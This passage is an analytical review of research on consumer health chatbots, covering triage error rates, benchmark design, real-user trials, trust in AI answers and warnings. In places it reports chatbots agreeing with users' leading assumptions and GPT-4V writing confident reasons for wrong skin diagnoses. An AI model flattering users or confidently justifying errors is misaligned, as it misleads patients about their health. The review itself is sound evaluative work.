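Most of the over-triage of mild cases happened when ChatGPT Health had no test results. It over-triaged the case in 95 percent of those responses, compared with 34 percent when the message included results. Some of this advice is hard to call an error. For example, the physicians decided that a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, probably from hemorrhoids, could monitor it at home, but many doctors would want to see that patient at some point.

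In about 35 responses, the chatbot recommended overly urgent care for patients who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours. The only more urgent level is the emergency department, so what Healthcare Brew (2026) reported, that the chatbot sent nobody without an emergency there, can't be true of the whole test.

Another widely quoted number, an odds ratio of 11.7, measures the effect of the anchoring statements, but only in the vignettes with two acceptable levels. In those vignettes, the recommendation shifted in 3.3 percent of responses without an anchoring statement and in 13.3 percent with one. The raw share rose fourfold, and the odds ratio is larger because the statistical model compares responses within the same case. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care, and many were from one acceptable answer to the other. In the vignettes with a single correct level, anchoring did not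 increase under-triage. The result therefore shows that a relative's remark can change the chatbot's recommendation in a borderline case, but not that it will make the chatbot miss a clear emergency.

Race and gender had no statistically significant effect. The emergency sample was too small to rule one out, as the researchers acknowledge.

### The crisis messages

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show users at risk of suicide a banner with the 988 crisis line number. The team tested this with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again using two versions of each scenario and 16 variants of each version. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario where the patient had identified a method of suicide, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message gave only symptoms, and never when it also included normal medical data such as laboratory values. In two other scenarios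 with an identified method, it never appeared.

Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk," appearing more reliably in lower-risk cases. Whether that is right depends on how one scenario, which accounts for 23 of the 41 alerts, is classified. Its title describes passive suicidal thoughts, meaning a wish to be dead without an intention to act, but the results table lists it under active ones. If it counts as passive, the alert appeared in 39 percent of passive cases and 10 percent of active ones. If it counts as active, the rates are 6 percent and 20 percent, which reverses the pattern. "Erratic" is therefore a safer description than "inverted," though erratic alerts are still a serious problem in a safety feature.

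### The asthma case

The 52 percent figure is based on 64 emergency responses from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergency in 33 of these responses, 28 of which were for the asthma scenario.

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours. Four uses of a rescue inhaler have helped only partly. In the version with test results, the patient's blood oxygen is slightly low at 93–94 percent, and they can blow out air at only 320 liters a minute, against a personal best of 520. The most worrying result is the blood carbon dioxide level of 46, just above normal. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that the patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately. The correct answer was to go to the emergency department.

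In 13 of 16 variants, ChatGPT Health told this patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. In one explanation, it described the carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation but said the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Several explanations listed the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. The advice was based on how ill the patient was at that moment and not on the danger that the illness would get worse.

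In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat, and acid builds up in the blood. In this scenario, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes reports thirst, frequent urination and mild nausea. When ChatGPT Health was given only these symptoms, it recommended the emergency department every time. When it was also given laboratory results that met the diagnostic criteria, it recommended waiting in 5 of 16 variants. In one of those five, it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but still recommended waiting, citing the patient's alertness and stable oxygen level.

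These patients are unusual users of a consumer product. A blood carbon dioxide level comes from a laboratory test, so a clinician would probably act on the result before the patient could type it into a chatbot. In the prompt, the results have just appeared in the patient's portal, which would explain how the patient could act on them first.

In the published peer review file, a referee objected that four emergency vignettes were too few for such a prominent claim. The researchers responded by testing four textbook emergencies on January 27: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17 percent, but that figure would be just as arbitrary, because it depends on how many easy cases the researchers chose to add. The referee also pointed out that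 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if changing the patient's race or gender makes no difference to the answer.

### OpenAI's reply and a re-test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design of the Mount Sinai test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold." The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a recommendation from a single message. NPR reported that OpenAI also complained that researchers had used an older version of ChatGPT, apparently referring to a separate Oxford trial with members of the public. That complaint would now be fair about the Mount Sinai test too.

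The unusual prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, answer with one of four letters, state its confidence as a percentage, and choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. The researchers did not try any other wording. They argued that a real patient's incomplete description would probably lead to worse answers than their tidy vignettes, so their error rates were likely a minimum.

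In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney tested whether the format mattered. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original wording and a version rewritten in a patient's words, and for each version they asked the models to answer either with a letter or in ordinary prose. Two language models then converted the prose answers into letters.

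| Wording and type of answer | All vignettes: acceptable answers | Four emergency vignettes: under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, written answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, written answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The overall scores barely changed, but under-triage of emergencies tripled between the lowest and highest rows. The written answers show why. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or no test was available. The graders usually recorded that as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours." The scale has no level for "today," so sensible advice counted as a missed emergency. When the same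 models had to choose from lettered options for the same patient, they picked the emergency department every time.

Forcing a model to pick a letter can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment, the group tested models on its own asthma case, for which the correct answer was the emergency department. GPT-5.2 chose that answer in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it wrote freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 correct runs with letters to 25 with free text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats. The group then claimed that natural conversation fixes triage errors, but withdrew the claim when the larger re-test pointed the other way.

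The asthma case without test results stayed difficult in every format, but its answer key is open to dispute. The physician who checked the re-test's grading didn't agree that a patient who can speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses must go to the emergency department. That is the opinion of one doctor, who is also a co-author, whereas the Mount Sinai physicians based their answer on published asthma guidelines.

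The group behind the re-test couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, so the re-test doesn't show that the product is safe. It does undermine the use of 52 percent as a general rate of missed emergencies. In the Mount Sinai data, ChatGPT Health was reliable when an emergency was unmistakable, but not when a patient was getting steadily worse without yet looking very ill, and such patients are also the most likely to ask a chatbot whether they can wait.

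### Questions that invite a bad answer

Vignettes about urgency leave out most of what people ask about, such as diets, supplements and treatments they have read about. In a BMJ Open audit, researchers asked five chatbots deliberately open or leading questions. They rated about half of the 250 responses as problematic and about a fifth as highly problematic.

A leading question assumes the answer the user hopes for. Someone who asks which supplements work best against a disease has assumed that some do, and a good reply has to challenge that assumption before it can help. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so leading questions should produce more errors than neutral ones. An open question lets the chatbot bring in weak evidence that a yes-or-no question would not have called for. People ask both leading and open questions, so the audit is a useful test of a real weakness. But its questions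 were chosen to find that weakness, so its results don't show that half of all health answers are bad.

### Real conversations in four countries

Researchers need real users' questions to measure how often chatbots give unsafe answers in ordinary use, but those questions are private. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories. The study covers ChatGPT in general, not the ChatGPT Health product. The 1,252 donors supplied 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health.

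The researchers used a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to rate how likely each reply was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be, and how good the reply's warnings and referrals to professionals were. The model then gave each reply an overall safety score from 1 to 7. The researchers scored each conversation by its worst reply and called a score of 3 or less high-risk.

By that measure, 21 percent of health conversations were high-risk in Nigeria, 22 percent in India and Brazil, and 26 percent in Pakistan. The share was lowest for general health information, at 8 to 12 percent, and rose to 33 to 40 percent for questions about the user's own symptoms and 40 to 48 percent for questions about managing a condition or its medicines. In one conversation, ChatGPT suggested diet and exercise to a user whose hemoglobin was 6.6, a level of anemia that needs urgent care. In another, it listed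 only harmless causes for chest pain during exertion. It also advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

The researchers then asked whether the advice was safe for the particular person who received it. They used each user's earlier conversations to build a profile of lasting facts, such as illnesses, medicines, habits and family troubles, and gave it to the grading model along with the reply. In the 5,657 conversations where this was possible, the high-risk share rose from 29 to 45 percent, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe no longer did.

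Scores for fitness advice changed the most. ChatGPT had recommended heavy weightlifting to a user in India. Without the user's profile, the grading model identified only the risk of a strained muscle and scored the advice 6. The profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine, so heavy lifting could cause a hernia, and the score fell to 1. A doctor who knew the patient would probably have caught this, but one who saw only the chatbot's reply would have had no reason to object beyond the risk of a strained muscle.

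Early in the period, ChatGPT could not draw on a user's past conversations. Some of these failures therefore reflect missing information more than bad medical judgment. Better memory or connected records could prevent them, but only if the model uses the added information to give warnings. In the high-risk cases the researchers read, the relevant fact had often come up earlier, and ChatGPT had adapted its tone and content to the user without making its advice more cautious.

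### Did newer models give safer answers?

In these conversations, the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries. It went from 11 to 29 percent in India and from 6 to 35 percent in Brazil. GPT-5.2 had lower rates than GPT-5.1 in every country, most clearly in India and Nigeria, but its figures are uncertain because it handled as few as 30 conversations in one country. GPT-5 mini did worse than the full GPT-5 in all four countries.

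Roy Chowdhury and Garimella are cautious about what caused the trend. It remained after they adjusted for country and type of question, and it also appeared among 240 people who had used both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, whose high-risk share rose from 19 to 28 percent. But people may ask harder questions once they trust a chatbot. The scoring could also explain part of the rise. Because the worst reply determines a conversation's score, a longer conversation has more chances to be labeled high-risk, and newer models may keep people talking longer. A detailed answer also leaves more to criticize than a reply that says to ask a doctor.

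One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and sorted them by type of failure. In 50 of them, the chatbot failed to refer the user to a professional. Many of these answers were also dangerous for other reasons. But a grading scheme that rewards referral gives a correct answer less credit if it doesn't send the user to a doctor. That is reasonable for a user with severe anemia, but a referral adds little for someone who can't get an appointment.

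### CARE-Bench

A fairer comparison gives every model the same questions, as *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) did with 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark has 500 cases reconstructed from medical dialogues and consultations. Most cases unfold in stages as the patient reveals more, and at each stage the model should take one of four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care. The reported results come from 269 stages held back for testing.

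They ran every model twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

| | GPT-5.5, patient's words only | GPT-5.5, with instruction | Claude Opus 4.7, patient's words only | Claude Opus 4.7, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 47.6% | 56.1% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Urgent cases not sent to urgent care | 15.7% | 9.8% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
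| Care recommended when the right action was self-care or a question | 43.1% | 56.9% | 34.1% | 48.0% |

The added instruction made both models miss fewer urgent cases but send more people to a doctor unnecessarily. Much of the low overall score comes from the models not asking questions. When the 11 models should have asked for more information, they did so on average 19 percent of the time without the instruction and 34 percent with it. This supports Lin's complaint about follow-up questions, and it rests on far more data. It also weakens OpenAI's defense that ChatGPT Health is designed for follow-up questions, because the models tested usually didn't ask them when they should have.

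The scoring is strict about this, however. In one of the researchers' examples, a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 told the user to sit or lie down, listed the symptoms that would justify calling 911, went through common harmless causes, and asked four useful questions. The researchers object that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in this reply. They are right that it is unclear, but it does contain the warning that could save the user's life. In the main test, a limit on reply length may have made the results worse by cutting off some questions at the end. The researchers estimate that this could have affected 14 percent of replies when the chatbot was given only the patient's words.

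CARE-Bench gives some support to the finding that newer or larger models are not automatically safer. Without the instruction, the small GPT-5.4 Mini missed 3 of 51 urgent cases and GPT-5.5 missed 8. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, chose the correct action slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7. These gaps could be due to chance, and the researchers warn against ranking the models. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, missed 86 percent of urgent cases. The 11 models tested do not include GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released to ChatGPT users.

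### Why the rates differ so much

Whether advice counts as an error depends on how a study defines one. In the re-test's ketoacidosis case, a model told the patient to check her ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high. This is under-triage on the Mount Sinai scale. It would probably be correct in CARE-Bench, where same-day care counts as urgent care. It would probably also score well under the scheme Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used, because it contains a referral and a specific warning.

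The graders also disagree with one another. When the physician in the re-test reconsidered 15 disputed answers, the physician's own judgment of the right urgency matched the official answer key in only 6. In CARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and then classified every model's replies, including its own. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 120 classifications, and one agreed with 95 percent and the other with 85 percent. People checked the grading of the real conversations less thoroughly. One researcher, not working as a clinician, confirmed that the conversations labeled high-risk had identifiable faults, but nobody checked systematically for dangerous answers that the grading model had passed.

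Vignettes differ from real questions in ways that both raise and lower the error rate. They make the task easier by giving exact durations and counts of inhaler doses and leaving out irrelevant worries, but harder because the patient can't answer the chatbot's questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that when prompts used a patient's wording, 60 percent of written answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report. They consider a test with scripted replies to the chatbot's questions the most important experiment still missing. CARE-Bench comes closer to this than a single vignette does, but its patients reveal the next facts regardless of what the chatbot asked.

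The error rate among emergencies is a poor guide to the error rate among all questions. ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies, about 3 percent of its 960 responses, and GPT-5.5 missed 8 urgent cases, also about 3 percent of its 269. Both percentages depend on how many emergencies the researchers put into the test, and they exclude every other kind of harmful answer. The 21 to 26 percent from real conversations covers many more kinds of risk, but a high-risk rating does not mean that following the advice would hurt the patient.

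These figures don't give exact bounds for *e*, but they show how much its value matters in the earlier model, which favored direct advice once *e* fell to 3%. With *e* at 20% and the other invented numbers unchanged, the risk from direct advice is 12%, and a doctor's review cuts it to about 6%.

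## Do people decide better when they ask a chatbot, and do they act on the answers?

Patients' decisions depend on what they type and how they interpret the reply, as well as on the chatbot errors described in the last section. In a British trial, people who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people who used their normal sources, but they were worse at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms. The same chatbots did much better when researchers gave them the full case. In other experiments, people trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. Detailed warnings lowered their trust but didn't make them more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

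### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the British trial, which Andrew Bean's team at Oxford ran with 1,298 adults between August and October 2024. The team gave each participant up to two of ten written scenarios and asked them to act as though they were the patient at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache on a Friday night at the cinema. Others involve gallstones, pneumonia, anemia and a common cold.

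Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

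The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the site of Britain's National Health Service. The trial therefore compares chatbots with the sources most chatbot users would otherwise use.

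Each participant then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. The team collected 600 answers per group. They also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
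| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone: chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Across all groups, participants chose the right care about 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the controls. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than was needed.

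Chatbot users were significantly worse than controls at naming a relevant condition. The study's abstract understates this result by describing them as no better. The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, and they were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

The trial measured an *intention-to-treat effect*, the effect of being offered a chatbot, whether or not the person used it. A few people in the control group used a chatbot anyway, which would make the difference between the groups look slightly smaller than it should. That can't explain why the control group did better at naming conditions.

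Matching the controls on triage may not mean that the chatbots helped. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, asked 5,000 US adults to judge vignettes before and after an internet search. The participants' diagnoses improved slightly, but their triage did not. If British adults are similar, the chatbots in the Oxford trial did only as well on triage as a source that doesn't help people decide how urgently they need care.

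### Where information went missing

The table shows that the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given the full scenario, but in only 69 percent of their conversations with participants. About a third of participants' final answers named a relevant condition, which means that many participants left out a correct suggestion the model had given them.

On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 39 percent of those were right, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions. The scoring may explain part of the second loss, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and shorter lists have fewer chances to match.

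The researchers also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts the chatbot needed, and in nine of those the participant never added any of them. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have suggested gallstones.

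The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, once "pre-eclampsia" and once "Saudi Arabia." One chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency line, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK. Some participants corrected such mistakes, including one who identified a kidney stone after correcting Llama 3's misreading of the symptoms.

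Two participants who described the student's headache to GPT-4o got opposite advice. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care, which was correct because the student had a bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is one of the most important facts for this illness. The first left that out, as the woman with migraine in the first section might have done. The researchers nevertheless present this as a case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages.

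GPT-4o still gave the first participant bad advice on the facts it had. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, which is also an emergency. GPT-4o would have learned the missing fact if it had asked how the pain began.

A doctor who read the first conversation would probably have asked that question, so a review could have prevented this error. Review would help less with the second loss. If a chatbot has already named the right condition, a doctor who only approves its answers will approve that one, but the patient may still pick another condition from the list. To prevent that, the doctor would have to tell the patient which possibility to act on.

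### Would newer models do better?

All three models in the trial date from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but they doubt that higher scores will necessarily lead users to better decisions. In their data, test scores and users' decisions were largely unrelated. They tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the trial, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right.

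Researchers could test new models faster with simulated patients. The Oxford team tried this by having GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, better than the human participants on both counts. They were also far more uniform, with either all ten or none choosing the right level of care in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get wrong, so a good score with simulated patients is poor evidence that a chatbot is safe for real ones.

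The better evidence on newer models concerns the first loss, the information patients leave out. The models in CARE-Bench, which included GPT-5.5, usually didn't ask for missing information when they should have. So if a patient doesn't mention that her headache came on suddenly, even a newer model may not ask about it.

A trial in China that ended in July 2025 tested newer models on far more people. Its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists an enrollment of 6,360. A fuller copy of the entry on the website of Syfrah (2025), last updated in November 2025, describes the design but gives no results.

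Participants each read one of 48 short vignettes and, without help, listed up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then answered again using the tool they had been randomly assigned, either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine such as Baidu. Because the trial recorded answers before and after participants used the tool, it can show how often they changed a wrong decision to a right one, and how often they did the reverse. The Oxford trial recorded only final answers, so it couldn't separate the two.

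The Chinese trial could produce a more favorable result than Oxford's for reasons that have little to do with better models. Its vignettes are short, so participants can easily pass on all the facts, perhaps by pasting in the whole text, which would remove most of the first loss. Participants can also list three causes, which gives them more chances to be right. The researchers excluded people who finished in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group, but under three in the search group. The limits may differ because chatting takes longer, but if careless participants tend to hurry, the stricter limit would remove more of them from the DeepSeek group and make the chatbot look more helpful.

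### Trust in wrong answers

Patients could protect themselves from bad advice if they could recognize it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can. *NEJM AI* published this MIT study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The study used a language model at least as old as the 2024 preprint, so the accuracy of the model's answers is weak evidence of how accurate current chatbots are, but the findings about readers may be more applicable today.

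The researchers took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them, and had the model answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. They rated 56 percent of the answers as high accuracy and 44 percent as low, but an answer could be rated low if most of the physicians said only "maybe."

In the first experiment, 98 people read a mix of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers, and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each. They were right 50 to 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They rated their certainty at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

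In the second experiment, another 96 people rated the answers without knowing the source. They found the accurate AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the inaccurate answers, even where the advice could be harmful, but nobody in the study had to act on it.

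The comparison is weaker evidence for AI than it sounds, because the doctors on HealthTap wrote quickly and sometimes badly. Their answers averaged 47 words, and one, about taping a football player's fingers, is full of typos. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand, including the inaccurate ones. They may have favored clearly written answers because they could judge the writing but not the medicine.

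One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the cause is usually a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. The AI said surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed." To someone without medical training, the AI's answer could seem more careful.

Similarly, people who used GPT-4o in the Oxford trial made no better decisions than the controls, but afterwards they were more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident."

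In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues labelled each answer with its supposed source. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had given them. If patients also act more readily on advice that a doctor has approved, *a* in the model from the second section would be higher when advice goes through a doctor.

### Do people follow the advice?

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured how easily an AI recommendation changes someone's mind. Their 81 participants read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, and then heard a recorded voice recommend a diagnosis and give its reasons in two or three sentences. Participants believed the advice came from an AI, but the researchers had scripted it to agree with their choice half of the time and contradict it the other half.

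Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of trials when the voice disagreed with them and in 1.2 percent when it agreed. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, a preference for information that supports what one already believes. The gap alone is weak evidence for that, because people who have just been told they are right have little reason to change their minds. The participants' confidence is better evidence, because it rose when the voice agreed and barely changed when it disagreed.

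The agreement or disagreement depended only on the participant's first choice, not on which diagnosis was correct. The 45.7 percent therefore shows how persuasive a short explanation can be, whether or not it is accurate. A patient who wrongly thinks she has a migraine could become more certain if a chatbot agrees, and the same chatbot could talk another patient out of a correct suspicion. However, the experiment was small, and most participants came from the researchers' own networks. Doctors hadn't checked the cases, and the participants weren't ill.

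This seems to conflict with the Oxford trial, where people often ignored correct suggestions. The results may differ because the recorded voice recommended a single diagnosis, while the Oxford chatbots usually offered several and left the choice to the user. People may follow a clear recommendation fairly readily but choose badly from a list. If so, a chatbot that gave one firm answer would help more people when it was right and harm more when it was wrong.

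None of these participants were making decisions about their own health. The Gallup survey in the second section did ask real users, and some said AI had led them to skip a visit. This is direct evidence that people act on what chatbots tell them, though it relies on users' memory.

### Do warnings help?

The most common warning is a recommendation to see a professional. In *Curbside Chatbots*, an audit of mental health advice from AI models, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) measured how often the models give this warning. They wrote 19 cases, including depression, anorexia and ordinary grief, and presented each as a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing herself. They asked 41 models five questions about treatment for each version and collected 35,055 answers.

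About 85 percent of the answers advised seeing a professional. The share was 95 percent when the question came from a patient or relative and 66 percent when it came from a clinician. Only 11 percent included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Individual models differed much more in their use of the disclaimer than in how often they advised patients to see someone:

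| | Advised a clinician to consult a professional | Advised a patient to consult a professional | Told a patient it was not a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54% | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 77% | 100% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 99% | 28% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 51% | 62% | 1% |

These referral figures are probably somewhat too high. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the models under audit, classified all the answers. In a sample of 200, it labeled 85 percent as recommending a professional, while human readers labeled 74 percent that way. The readers agreed only weakly with each other, perhaps because it is hard to say whether "a therapist could help with this" counts as a recommendation. They agreed much more closely on whether an answer included a disclaimer that the chatbot is not a doctor.

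If a chatbot tells every patient to see a professional, a patient can't tell from that advice whether her own case is urgent. GPT-5.6 Sol gave this advice to practically every patient, including one grieving for a spouse who had died three weeks earlier, whom the researchers had chosen as a case that might need no treatment. A useful warning would have to include how soon to seek care and what would make the case an emergency.

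The audit also found that models gave patients less information than clinicians about the same case. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When the researchers asked generally what the models would recommend, 92 percent of answers to clinicians included the drug, but only 18 percent of answers to patients did. The share for patients rose to 79 percent when they asked specifically about medication. Caution about suggesting a prescription drug to patients may be justified, but they can't ask about a treatment they have never heard of. The difference also gives clinician tools an advantage unrelated to catching errors, since a doctor who describes the case in clinical language gets a fuller answer from the same model.

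Chatbot companies also show a general warning under the conversation, such as "AI can make mistakes." Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a more detailed warning works better. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either that general warning or a series of cards, each explaining one risk with an example of a health conversation in which the AI had answered badly. Some participants got cards about AI in general and others got cards about health, with or without an explanation of how language models produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with answers written by GPT-5.2.

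The warning cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect. Cards about health lowered it more than general ones, and explanations of how the models work had no clear additional effect. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions. People preferred the chatbot for company when lonely, whichever warning they had seen.

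Lower trust is an improvement only if people become more skeptical of wrong answers than of right ones, and the experiment didn't test that. Participants also reported how confident they were in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions, and the cards made no significant difference overall. Among people who knew more about AI, those who had seen the cards were more confident than those who had seen only the short line. Among people who don't enjoy thinking through complicated problems, the cards were associated with lower confidence. The warnings may therefore have given the most practical help to people who needed it least, although people who knew less about AI lost more of their trust.

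The study had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the short line has any effect. It also measured trust shortly after participants had read the cards, each of which stayed on screen for at least five seconds and included a prompt to respond. Patients worried about a symptom may not read a warning that carefully, and a company that wants people to use its product has little reason to make them.

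Some ethicists argue that medical AI should sound like a machine, so that patients don't confuse it with a doctor. In the voice experiment, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested this subtler reminder by giving half of the recommendations in a warm, human-sounding voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, synthetic one. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but it had no measurable effect on how often they changed their diagnosis.

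## Do doctors catch the AI errors that patients miss?

Doctors catch some of these errors and miss many others. In a recent experiment with photographs of skin, wrong AI advice lowered laypeople's accuracy by up to 21 percentage points but hardly changed primary care doctors' accuracy. However, those doctors were so rarely right without AI that they had little accuracy to lose. In two other experiments, where doctors otherwise did well, wrong advice made them do much worse. Doctors also reject correct advice, which matters more as AI systems improve.

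### Laypeople and moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. They collected the data in 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

The laypeople each judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Half of the pictures in the pool showed melanomas. Participants had first read a short guide to the warning signs, such as an irregular border. They also saw the verdict of an AI model trained on skin images. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right about exactly 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only the verdict and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of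 the areas that had influenced the model, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, explained diagnoses made by a separate image model. The researchers gave it each diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for brief reasons, so its explanations always supported the image model's conclusion. When the image model misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the text sound more confident. A chatbot allowed to express doubt might mislead people less.

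| What laypeople saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change over all pictures | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| With similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The changes are in percentage points, and ten pictures at +13.4 and two at −21.1 average about +7.7. People followed the AI most closely when it gave a written explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. Compared with the AI's verdict alone, the extra gain and the extra loss could each be due to chance, but the gap between gain and loss was significantly wider with written explanations.

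AI help raised laypeople's accuracy by about 11 points on harmless moles but by less than one point on melanomas. It spared them some false alarms but barely helped them find more cancers.

### How accurate the AI has to be

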